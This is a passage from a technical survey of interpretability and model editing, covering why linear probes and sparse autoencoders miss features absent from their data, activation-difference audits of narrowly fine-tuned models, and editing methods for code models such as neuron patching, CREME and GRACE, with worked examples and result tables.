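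Good reconstruction doesn't show whether a network has kept a feature either. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models for five rounds on text that each model had generated itself, and compared them with controls trained on real text. The original autoencoder got worse and worse at reconstructing the activations, but adapting it to each new version of the model largely fixed this. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, adapting it also restored the performance of probes that could use all the entries, but not of probes limited to the few most useful ones. The information was still there but spread over more entries.

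Their explanation is that reconstruction depends on the space that the entries span together, not on the individual directions. For example, any two perpendicular directions in a plane can reconstruct every point in it equally well, but a property that lies along one direction in one pair may need both directions in another. An adapted autoencoder can therefore have a low reconstruction error even if its entries no longer correspond to the old features. Kissane and colleagues had adapted a Mistral autoencoder to the chat model using 5 million tokens, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million. They did not check whether its entries were equally interpretable.

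## Why probing misses a feature that its data lack

A researcher studying what fine-tuning did to a network may probe it with the fine-tuning data, which are usually at hand. If those data lack a feature, a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on the resulting activations will miss it, whether the network has retained, suppressed or overwritten it. For example, if a company fine-tunes a model on files that are all indented with spaces, the activations from those files can't show whether the model still represents tabs.

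### What a linear probe learns from its data

A linear probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w, adds a bias b, and converts the score w·h + b into a probability p. Let y be 1 for examples with the feature and 0 for the others. For each example, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to w is (p − y)h, so gradient descent always changes w by some multiple of h. If w starts at zero, it remains a weighted sum of the activations in the training data:

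w = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + cₙhₙ.

If a direction u is at right angles to all of these activations, every product hᵢ·u is zero, so w·u is also zero. The probe's score therefore stays the same however far an activation moves along u. Adding the usual squared penalty on large weights doesn't change this, because it only shrinks w.

The same algebra that kept fine-tuning from changing features absent from the data in the first layer of Kumar and colleagues' linear network also prevents a probe from detecting them.

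Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect files that break a rule of four-space indentation. In a simplified layer with two dimensions, four-space files lie at (0, 0) and two-space files at (1, 0). The training data contain only these two kinds, so gradient descent can change only the first of the probe's two weights, along with its bias. When the weights w reach (6, 0), the bias b is about −2.8. The table shows the probe's results on tab-indented files, which it was not trained on. The tab direction is at right angles to the two-space direction in one case and has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it in the other.

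| File | Activation | Score | Probability of a broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four spaces | (0, 0) | −2.8 | 6% |
| Two spaces | (1, 0) | 3.2 | 96% |
| Tabs, at right angles | (0, 1) | −2.8 | 6% |
| Tabs, cosine 0.3 | (0.3, 0.95) | −1.0 | 27% |

If the directions for tabs and for two spaces are at right angles, a tab-indented file gets the same score as a file that follows the rule. If they overlap, the score rises, but the probe's output is still "no". The two activations have the same length, so the weak response reflects only how much their directions overlap, not how strongly the network represents tabs.

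Real probing data rarely lack a direction completely. In a layer with 768 dimensions, 300 examples span a subspace of at most 300 dimensions, and a random direction has on average 39% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. With several thousand examples, the activations usually span the whole space. The probe may then give some weight to the tab direction, but only because other features and noise overlap with it. Random starting weights, or an optimizer such as Adam that rescales each weight separately, can also give the direction some weight unrelated to tabs.

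The problem is more obvious if the researcher tries to train a probe for tabs on files that all use spaces. Every label is then 0, and the probe can fit the data by lowering b alone. If the researcher has first subtracted the average activation, as is common, and w starts at zero, it stays there under gradient descent on the full dataset. Because w is zero, every example gets the same p, so the change in w is proportional to the sum of the centred activations, which is zero. The probe is 100% accurate on other files that use only spaces, but it doesn't use the activations.

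### A feature that always appears with something else

A probe can also mislead when its data contain the feature. Suppose that every tab-indented file in the data comes from an old project that also used Windows line endings. These files lie at (1, 1), with tabs on the first axis and line endings on the second, and all other files lie at (0, 0). Gradient descent from zero keeps the two weights equal. When w reaches (3, 3), b is about −2.6, and the probe gives the old project's files a 97% probability of tabs. It gives 60% to a file with either tabs or Windows line endings alone.

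This can make a lost feature look intact. If fine-tuning overwrites the tab feature but not the line-ending feature, the old project's files move to (0, 1). A probe refitted to the new activations separates those files perfectly from the rest, even though the network no longer represents tabs.

The choice of negative examples determines which correlates a probe can rule out. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are all names of other people, the probe may instead pick up a feature for political content in general. If they are random tokens, few of them refer to people, so the probe may pick up a feature for people in general.

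They found such a case when looking for a neuron that marks the titles of scientific papers. One neuron distinguished titles from random other tokens with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found.) But titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

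Even a large sample can miss what a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues ran a small model on 300 million tokens and found that one neuron responded to many unrelated phrases. When they used 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations occurred within German words beginning with "Schönhe".

The correlate can also be an accident of how someone collected the data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one task was to tell ChatGPT text from human text. A single autoencoder entry did this fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe on the activations had learned the same shortcut.

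### When a negative result means something

If the feature is present but rare, a probe may fail just because it has too few examples. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how rare a feature can be before probes fail. They tested whether six language models represent the gender, race, religion or age mentioned in a sentence. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in the relevant words, such as "man" and "woman". To make the feature rarer, they added neutral sentences about a "person", which they labelled at random.

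The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences mentioned it, AUC for the same models was between 0.67 and 0.73.

The drop follows from simple counting. Let α be the share of examples that show the feature, and suppose the probe always recognises it when it is there. The probe then ranks a pair correctly unless neither example shows the feature, in which case it has to guess. This gives

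AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2,

or 0.755 at α = 0.3. The measured values are lower because a probe trained on 300 sentences isn't the best possible one. At α = 0.01, even the best probe reaches only 0.51. A nonlinear probe can't do better under the same assumptions, because the neutral examples carry no information about their labels. The same dilution would occur with tabs if a researcher labelled whole files but recorded activations at random tokens, and only some of those activations reflected the indentation style.

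Whether 0.51 is distinguishable from chance depends on the sample. With n test examples, half of them positive, AUC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), while a rare feature raises it by about α. For an even chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, α has to be at least

α ≈ 1.645 / √(3n).

With 300 examples, a feature must appear in about 5.5% of them for a probe to find it. Finding a feature that appears in 1% of examples takes about 9,000 examples, and finding one that appears in 0.1% takes about 900,000. These numbers assume the best possible probe. On artificial data, trained probes needed a share about 2 to 2.5 times as high, or roughly four to six times as many examples for the same share.

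Chance-level probe accuracy is therefore evidence that a model lacks a feature only if the same data would have revealed the feature had it been there. After fine-tuning, a researcher can check this by running the same inputs through the pretrained model. If a probe detects tabs in the pretrained model but not in the fine-tuned one, a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the failure.

Weak positive results can also be misleading. When Hai and Li applied their procedure to pure noise and treated five random splits of the same data as independent, they got false detections in 22% to 37% of cases instead of 5%. Correlates are also harder to notice when the feature is rare. Hai and Li made gender labels in the training data depend on whether a sentence was about a profession or a character trait. When 30% of sentences mentioned gender, this lowered AUC on balanced test data from 0.699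 to 0.615, although each value comes from a single random draw. No drop was visible when every sentence mentioned gender.

Probing the entries of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations doesn't solve the problem of rare examples. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 113 classification tasks. They compared a set of ordinary probing methods with the same set plus autoencoder probes, each time choosing the method that did best on validation data. Adding the autoencoder probes didn't improve average performance at any share. The study didn't test very rare features, though, since 5% of a thousand examples is still 50.

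### Fine-tuning length as a confounder

A probe with plenty of examples can show that a feature has become harder to detect, but not that this happened because the fine-tuning data lacked it. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on tasks with very different amounts of data. They then tested whether a probe on its last layer could detect that two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The probe scored 83.2% on the pretrained model. The table shows the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

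| Fine-tuning task | Size of full dataset | Full dataset | 7,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 |
| Is the sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 |

The gap between the grammar model and the question model is 35 points on their full datasets but 12 points with 7,000 examples each, so the kind of text may not explain the whole 35-point gap.

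Most of the effect of dataset size comes from the number of updates. After one pass through all the question pairs, the probe scored 73.3%. When Mehrafarin and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on only 7,000 pairs, it scored 73.2%. After up to five passes through the full dataset, accuracy dropped to 54.1%, which is close to chance if both classes are equally common.

They conclude that models fine-tuned on equally large datasets represent similar linguistic knowledge regardless of the task. The grammar task is a clear exception, since it was the only one that improved detection of swapped words, presumably because its ungrammatical sentences make word order relevant. The content of the data therefore still matters, but a fair comparison has to keep the number of updates fixed.

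### Why a rare feature may have no dictionary entry

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it also depends on its training data. It learns to minimise the average squared error of its reconstructions. Suppose a feature has its own direction and appears in a fraction p of the tokens with strength a. Leaving it out adds about p × a² to the average error. If the dictionary has a limited number of entries, training favours those that reduce the error most, which puts rare features at a disadvantage. If p is zero, an entry for the feature does not reduce the error, however large the dictionary is.

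A larger dictionary may not help much with a rare feature either, because the autoencoder can use the extra entries to describe common features more finely. Suppose a common feature with strength 1 is present in 1% of tokens and takes values around a circle, as times of day do. If m evenly spaced entries cover the circle and one is active at a time, the remaining error is about 0.01 × π²/(3m²). Going from 18 to 19 entries lowers this error by slightly more than 0.00001. The first entry for an equally strong feature present in one token in 100,000 would lower the error by 0.00001, so the common feature may get 19 entries before the rare one gets any.

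A rare feature also gives the autoencoder few examples to learn from. If the feature occurs once in 10 million tokens, a training set of 100 million tokens contains it about ten times.

A missing entry doesn't prove that the training data lacked the feature, though. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared only 30% of their features.

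### Detecting a class that the autoencoder never saw

The clearest test removes one feature from an autoencoder's training data and leaves the network unchanged. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with DINOv3, a pretrained image network, and photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained some autoencoders on all ten classes and others on all but tench, a freshwater fish. They then looked for entries, or combinations of entries active at the same time, that picked out tench photographs.

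In a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the k most active entries for each input, a single entry detected the tench with an F1 score of 0.98 when the training data included tench photographs. Without those photographs, no single entry did as well, but the best combination of entries still reached 0.80. In a ReLU autoencoder, which keeps every entry with a positive score, removing the tench photographs lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.74. Of the photographs selected by the combination that scored 0.74, 94% showed a tench, but it found only 61% of all tench photographs. Detection of the other nine classes hardly changed.

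A linear classifier on the network's activations separated tench from the other classes with almost no errors, so the network distinguished the fish throughout. The combination therefore missed 39% of tench photographs because of a gap in the dictionary, not in the network. A researcher with only the dictionary could easily have mistaken these misses for partial forgetting.

These results suggest that combining entries for other features is one way to detect a feature that the autoencoder's data lacked. A tench photograph presumably shares some properties with pictures of other classes, but few other images may activate all the entries for those properties. Each added entry excludes more photographs of other classes, but also some of tench, which explains the high precision and low recall.

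This approach has limits. Zhang and colleagues used labelled tench photographs to choose the combination, and one cannot tell from the dictionary alone which of the many possible combinations corresponds to a missing class. The tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate. A feature along a direction that the other entries hardly cover would be harder to recover, for the same reason that a linear probe gives it no weight.

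They also looked at pairs of entries in autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Some pairs had a clear meaning that neither entry had alone. For example, an entry for forms of "add" and an entry for verbs about sorting were both active on words for adding, inserting and deleting. A simple description fitted 31% of the pairs well, while others had no apparent meaning even though their entries were often active together.

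### Web text, chats and text from the model itself

A feature can be important to a chat model's behaviour and still be rare in the autoencoder's data. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied the direction that a small Qwen chat model uses to refuse requests. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable entries. Its most relevant entry was coarse and steered the model less well than the refusal direction did. An autoencoder trained on the same model's activations on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had more useful entries for refusal.

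The results were preliminary, but they show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well on average and still reconstruct the refusal direction poorly. The same group had found that autoencoders trained on a base model usually reconstruct a chat model's activations well. Refusals are rare in web text, so an error in the refusal direction hardly affects the average.

An entry may also cover only the form of a feature that the researcher tested. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences, and it did not activate at all on the French phrase. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines a more abstract feature, whether a question is answerable. Probes on the activations did better than autoencoder features within a single domain, and the autoencoder features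 transferred inconsistently to other domains.

Researchers can avoid choosing an external dataset by having the model generate the training text. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, generated about 100 million tokens from most of their models, using only a start-of-text marker as the prompt, and trained autoencoders on the activations. They measured stability as the share of entries that two autoencoders had in common when only their random starting weights differed.

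| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct instructions | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN instructions | 61.1% | 12.8% |

Pythia was not trained to follow instructions, so this kind of text is unfamiliar to it. In five other models, autoencoders trained on web text were mostly more stable than those trained on the model's own text. But the latter did better in 12 of 18 classification tests, which suggests that a more stable autoencoder is not necessarily more useful.

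Generated text has gaps too. In the eight models for which Cho and colleagues generated text, between 0.4% and 21% of the vocabulary occurred as the first token, so the models probably never began many kinds of text. As with generated replay, the text also lacks whatever the model rarely writes, so an autoencoder trained on it may have no entry for a suppressed feature.

### Inputs built to contain the feature

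The most direct remedy is to write inputs that contain the feature, along with matching inputs that don't. The q^R measure in the grammar experiments does this by swapping a deleted rule into sequences that otherwise follow the kept rules. For tabs, a script can convert the indentation of each file and leave everything else unchanged. The researcher can then choose how often the feature appears, and only direct consequences of the change, such as the number of characters in a line, can correlate with it.

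But constructed inputs may make the task too easy. Hai and Li's sentence pairs contained the words "man" and "woman", so a probe could succeed just by detecting those words. Likewise, a probe on the token after a tab may detect only the tab character, not the file's indentation style.

Constructed inputs can also hide a large change in a feature's strength. Hai and Li measured how far apart the two classes lie, in units of the spread within each class. This separation ranged from about 8 to 40 across their models, yet AUC was 1.000 in every case. For two bell-shaped clusters, AUC already exceeds 0.997 at a separation of 4. Fine-tuning could therefore weaken a feature tenfold, from 40 to 4, with almost no effect on AUC. Reporting the separation would reveal the change.

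Separation depends on how varied the inputs are. When another language model paraphrased the sentences, the separation for race in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 16.9 to 5.7, but AUC was still 0.990. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning should therefore use exactly the same inputs.

This approach solves the problem of a feature missing from the probing data only if a researcher can name the feature and write examples of it, so it doesn't help find features that nobody has thought of.

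### Activation differences on unrelated text

Researchers can sometimes discover what a model was fine-tuned on without using any text on that subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning. They took the difference between the two sets of middle-layer activations and averaged it across samples at each of the first five tokens.

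Researchers interpreted the average difference in two ways. They inserted it into the model's activations on a simple prompt to see which tokens the model then predicted, and they added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. In a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking cakes, the predicted tokens included "Culinary", and a request for a joke produced something like a recipe. Another model had learned to like cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In that case, the method revealed a subject not visible in the fine-tuning data.

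To test the method more objectively, they gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask the original and fine-tuned models five questions. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the activation differences did so for 39%.

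The method works because narrow fine-tuning adds a nearly constant shift to the activations. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activation along the shift with its value in the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them, which suggests the shift is a form of overfitting.

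The shift is weaker when the fine-tuning data are less uniform, and broad chat training produced little or no detectable shift. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced the shift considerably. When there were as many web documents as fine-tuning examples, the agent no longer identified even the broad purpose on average. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding web documents also made the model learn the false facts less well.

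Activation differences reveal features that were very frequent in the fine-tuning data, or that training pushed in the same direction on nearly every example. They reveal much less about features that were absent. Suppose fine-tuning on space-indented files changes how the model represents tabs, but only on inputs that contain tabs. If one web sample in 10,000 contains them, a change of length 1 on those samples adds only 0.0001 to the average difference. Running both models on tab-indented files would expose the change, but a researcher would first have to suspect that tabs were affected.

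## Editing chosen features in code models

PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, has deprecated the function `torch.svd()`, which means it has a replacement, `torch.linalg.svd()`, and will eventually be removed. A model that learned from older code keeps suggesting the old function. Outdated suggestions like this are common for a library's application programming interface (API), the set of functions it offers programmers. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 37.4% of the API predictions of GPT-3.5, an early chat model, were deprecated.

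Fine-tuning on a few corrected lines could fix the suggestion, but those lines would contain almost nothing else the model has learned. In *Neuron Patching*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023) warn that fine-tuning on so little data is likely to cause overfitting and forgetting. Retraining on a large, current codebase would bring the other features back into the data, but it costs too much to repeat for every new release. A filter could instead replace the old function name after the model writes it, but the user would have to wait while the filter checked the whole suggestion, and the new function may need different arguments.

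An edit changes chosen weights, neurons or activations to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Unlike methods that protect or block a feature during fine-tuning, it starts from a finished model. Lin and colleagues judge an edit by four criteria, which for `torch.svd()` would be:

- Effectiveness: the model writes the new function when it completes the code used for the edit.
- Generalization: it also does so when that code looks different but means the same.
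- Portability: it also does so in other programs where it used to write the old function.
- Specificity: its output stays the same on code that involves neither function.

Specificity therefore measures how well the model retains features that were absent from the edit's data. Other studies use "generalization" more broadly, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Patching the neuron behind a wrong token

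The method of Gu and colleagues, known as both MENT and MINT, corrects one wrong token at a time. It works on neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer. Such a neuron computes a single activation, multiplies it by a fixed vector r, and adds the result to the activations that the layers pass on. If the model predicts the wrong token, the method takes these steps:

1. It scores each neuron by its contribution to the wrong token, using activations and gradients, and keeps the ten highest.
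2. It uses the output layer to compute a vector for the right token and one for the wrong token. The difference between them, scaled to a standard length, is the direction s.
3. For each of the ten neurons, it tries replacing r with (r + αs) / (1 + α), where α is the smallest value that maximises the probability of the right token.
4. It patches the neuron that helps most. If the prediction is still wrong, it patches another, up to a limit of five.

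If r is (0.5, 0), s is (0, 1) and α is 1, the new vector is (0.25, 0.5). At an activation of 4, the neuron then adds (1, 2) instead of (2, 0). The patch takes effect on every input that activates the neuron, so its specificity depends on how selective the neuron already was.

Editing one neuron was nearly always enough to correct a token. In StarCoder2-3B, repairs raised the share of correct tokens from 81.0% to 93.5% for single lines of Python and from 61.9% to 86.1% for shell commands. Gu and colleagues tested the model on the same examples they had repaired, so these figures measure only effectiveness.

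The test for side effects used 450 short prompts, each with a wrong token and a right one. For CodeLlama-7B, a patch changed accuracy by 27.3 points on related prompts and 5.3 points on unrelated ones. For the older CodeGen-2B, the changes were 67.5 and 15.6 points. Without the coefficient α, the patches were stronger and both changes were larger, reaching 89.2 and 35.3 points in CodeGen.

The neurons that contribute most to an error are not always the best ones to patch. When the researchers ranked neurons by their contribution and skipped the trial in step 3, the change on related prompts in CodeLlama fell from 27.3 to 4.0 points.

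In one example, CodeGen called `distance.manhattan()`, which doesn't exist in SciPy, instead of `distance.cityblock()`. After the patch, the model also used the correct name when given a differently worded prompt about forklifts, and it still used `chebyshev()` for another kind of distance. But repairs can interfere with each other. After several patches to one shell command, StarCoder2 wrote `path_to` where it had correctly written `path/to` during the repair.

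### Making a misspelled prompt look like a clean one

Some failures depend on how the user words a request. *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which CodeLlama correctly computed 2ⁿ modulo p with `pow(2, n, p)`, but wrote `(n * 2) % p` when the prompt contained the misspellings "mmodulo" and "numerixs". The model can evidently write the correct code, but doesn't do so for the misspelled prompt.

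Their method, CREME, first looks for the layer where a correction helps most. It runs the misspelled prompt, replaces the activations of one layer with those from the clean prompt, and tests the resulting programs. The score of a layer is

(accuracy with replacement − accuracy when misspelled) / (accuracy when clean − accuracy when misspelled).

If accuracy is 60% with the clean prompt, 20% with the misspelled one and 50% with the replacement, the replacement recovers 30 of the 40 points lost, so the score is 0.75. CREME selects the layer with the highest score and trains one matrix in it for up to 20 steps. The loss is the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, plus 0.1 times the squared distance that the clean prompt's activations have moved during training. The second term works like replay with a single example. CREME needs tests to choose the layer, but it doesn't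 need a correct program as a training target.

Liu and colleagues made each edit with one pair of prompts and tested it on others with the same kind of error. For two kinds of error, an edit recovered on average 37% of the lost accuracy. Across 20 kinds, the average was about 30%, but it was only 16% for rephrased sentences. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the researchers kept only prompts where the error had lowered the pass rate by at least 0.3, and some of those may have scored unusually badly by chance.

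On clean prompts, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, though an average can hide damage to rare features.

The best layer to edit was most often layer 28 or 30 in CodeLlama and layer 17 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Editing a random middle layer instead reduced the recovered share by about a fifth, so finding the best layer helps, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on it.

Choosing which layers to edit can also improve specificity. Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on more than 70 deprecated functions. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, was the best at producing the new functions but also changed unrelated output. They then measured the average squared gradient in each layer for many functions. Their version of AdaLoRA skips layers with large gradients for every function and edits those that matter only for the target. It improved specificity by 79.1%, 67.6% and 45.5% in three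 models, with similar results on the other criteria. We would expect this if the damage comes from weights that many features share.

### Storing corrections outside the weights

GRACE stores its corrections in a separate memory instead of changing the shared weights. For each edit, it records the activation of the prompt's last token at one layer as a key. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, which is a replacement activation that makes the model produce the corrected output. For a new prompt, GRACE measures the distance between the prompt's activation and each key. If a key is close enough, its value replaces the activation. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

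In *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared GRACE with two methods that change weights, using requests for short pieces of Python. FT-L fine-tunes one matrix and limits how far each weight can move. ROME treats a layer's feed-forward weights as a memory and calculates a change that links the edited prompt to its new output. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for CodeLlama. In the last column, the output should match what the model wrote before the edit.

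| Method | Edited request | Same request, reworded | Similar but different request |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 4.8 | 0.5 | 68.6 |
| ROME | 48.2 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 93.7 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| A-GRACE | 93.6 | 64.5 | 37.5 |

GRACE failed on reworded requests because the last token's activation captures too little of the whole request's meaning. Rewordings were often as far from the key as requests for something else, so no single radius could separate the two.

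A-GRACE, which Li and colleagues developed from GRACE, averages the activations of all tokens and passes the result through a small encoder. They trained the encoder on pairs of requests with the loss

y × d² + (1 − y) × max(m − d, 0)²,

where d is the distance between the two encodings, m is a chosen margin, and y is 1 for rewordings and 0 for different requests. With m = 1.3, a pair at distance 1 has a loss of 1 if it is a rewording and 0.09 if it isn't. Training therefore pulls rewordings together and pushes different requests apart until they reach the margin.

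Li and colleagues conclude that A-GRACE generalizes much better without a significant loss elsewhere. This holds for their other task, summarizing functions in words, where exact matches on altered inputs rose from 11.5% to 97.1% and specificity stayed above 91%. But for the Python requests in the table, specificity fell from 92.9% to 37.5%, which means the memory often applied a correction to the wrong request. That test is demanding because it uses the five requests most similar to each edited one.

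### Writing a neuron without gradients

In *Kolpona*, Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026) added a neuron that activates only where a particular mistake begins. They did this in models that write Verilog, where a simulator can test every design. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, proposed the edits under their supervision, and the rules forbade gradients and fitted parameters.

Each neuron has three vectors. For normalised activations x, it adds

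u × silu(g·x) × (p·x),

where silu(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. The trigger g determines when the neuron is active. The read vector p measures something the model already represents, such as the kind of reset that the specification asks for, or supplies a constant. The write vector u changes the scores of chosen tokens.

To set the trigger, Farazi and colleagues collect activations from places where the mistake begins and from ordinary places. If d is the difference between the two averages, the trigger's input is approximately

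g·x = γ × (d·x − τ),

where the threshold τ lies above nearly all values of d·x at ordinary places, and γ is a gain. Suppose d·x is about 5 where the mistake begins and at most 2 elsewhere. With τ = 3 and γ = 4, the input is 8 in the first case and −4 or less in the second. The silu function turns these into about 8 and −0.07, so the neuron is nearly silent at ordinary places. One early edit with a shallower trigger affected every position, and they discarded it.

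The write vector also comes from a formula, which gives the shortest vector that changes the target tokens' scores by the desired amount and, to a first approximation, leaves the scores of a protected set of other tokens unchanged. For example, one neuron blocks the digits 2 to 9 after the model's output indicates that a binary number follows.

In a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, 16 such neurons raised the share of correct designs on the VerilogEval v2 benchmark from 31.7% to 55.4%. More than half of the gain came from the first round of edits, which mainly stopped the model from reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Answers that hit the token limit fell from 152 to 25 out of 312. One of the neurons that control this always lowers the score of the word "Wait", regardless of context. One of the failures that later edits targeted was found on VerilogEval itself, so the final score may be slightly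 optimistic. But the edits also doubled accuracy from 19% to 38% on RTLLM, a benchmark that was not used to build them.

### Testing whether an edit helps

After an edit, a model can by luck solve one more task than before, because a single changed token can alter everything that follows. Farazi and colleagues therefore run the model with and without the edit on the same new tasks, using the same random seeds, and count only the tasks that one version solves and the other fails.

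Suppose that 12 tasks are solved only after the edit and 2 only before it. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, each of these 14 tasks would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 12 in favour of the edited version would be

(91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.6%,

where 91, 14 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13 and 14 heads. Chance is then an unlikely explanation. This is the exact McNemar test.

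Farazi and colleagues used the full test only to confirm groups of edits. A single edit had to remove its target mistake, cause no new kind of failure, and win more tasks than it lost. The last condition is weak, because a useless edit would meet it about 40% of the time when results differ on 14 tasks. The group test guards against accepting a set of edits that did well only by chance. In that test, the edits from the last two rounds together gained 1.3 points on 10,824 practice problems. If the edits did nothing, the chance of a result at least that good would be 0.8%.

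### How targeted single edits are

In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing model-editing methods on 140 invented changes to Python functions. Because the changes are invented, no model could have learned them in pretraining. Some rename a function, while others add an argument, reorder the arguments or change what the function returns. The researchers replaced the real functions with the changed ones and ran the models' programs against tests.

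The generalization set tests what Lin and colleagues would call portability, using new problems that require the changed function. The specificity set contains problems about unchanged functions. Compiles@5 is the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts compiles, and Pass@5 is the share for which at least one passes every test.

Compiles@5 and Pass@5 were both 1.00 before editing. After a single edit, Compiles@5 on the generalization set fell to between 0.42 and 0.83, and Pass@5 fell to between 0.23 and 0.69. The table shows Pass@5 on the two sets.

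| Method | CodeLlama, generalization | CodeQwen, generalization | DeepSeek, generalization | CodeLlama, specificity | CodeQwen, specificity | DeepSeek, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| GRACE | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| A-GRACE | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MALMEN | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
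| MEMIT | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| PMET | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| ROME | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

MEMIT and PMET extend ROME to several layers. MALMEN trains a second network that turns gradients into weight changes. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did the most damage, except in CodeQwen. They were designed for facts about a named subject, such as a country's president, and a programming problem has no such subject to locate.

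The high starting scores make the damage from editing look larger than it is. Chhetri and colleagues appear to have kept only problems that the original model solved at least once in five attempts. Given five new attempts, the unedited model would fail to solve some of these. GRACE probably did almost no harm on the specificity set, where CodeLlama's Pass@5 fell from 1.00 to 0.92 but its success rate on a single attempt fell only from 71% to 70%.

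The low generalization scores may also arise because the edit damages the model or because it fails to teach the new function. GRACE leaves the model unchanged on prompts far from its keys, so its scores of 0.64 to 0.69 may be close to what an unedited model would score after the functions change. The benchmark's results don't include that control. FT-L may also have little effect on CodeLlama. In the study by Li and colleagues, a similar setup reproduced only 4.8% of the corrected outputs in CodeLlama, compared with 68.4% in CodeQwen.

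### Why the two kinds of failure differ

Chhetri and colleagues separate programs that don't compile from those that compile but fail the tests. Pass@5 is Compiles@5 (C) times the share of compiling cases that pass (Q). Each factor contributes to the drop in Pass@5 by its own change times the average of the other factor before and after the edit. For FT-L in CodeLlama, C falls from 1 to 0.76 and Q from 1 to 0.83. The contributions are 0.24 × 0.91 = 0.22 and 0.17 × 0.88 = 0.15, so compilation failures account for about 60% of the drop.

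Averaged over the three models, compilation accounts for 43% to 60% of the drop on the generalization set, depending on the method, and 6% to 40% on the specificity set. This is probably mainly because the compilation check also compares each call with the changed function. In one problem, `bin(n)` needed a new second argument. After FT-L, GRACE, A-GRACE or MALMEN edits, CodeLlama wrote an ordinary program with the old call, which counted as a compilation failure. After MEMIT, ROME or PMET edits, it wrote invalid Python.

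The old calls are still correct on the specificity set, so a model unaffected by the edit passes this check. The remaining failures are mostly programs that run but have the wrong logic, except that the more damaging methods also produce broken code.

### Passing the tests without the new function

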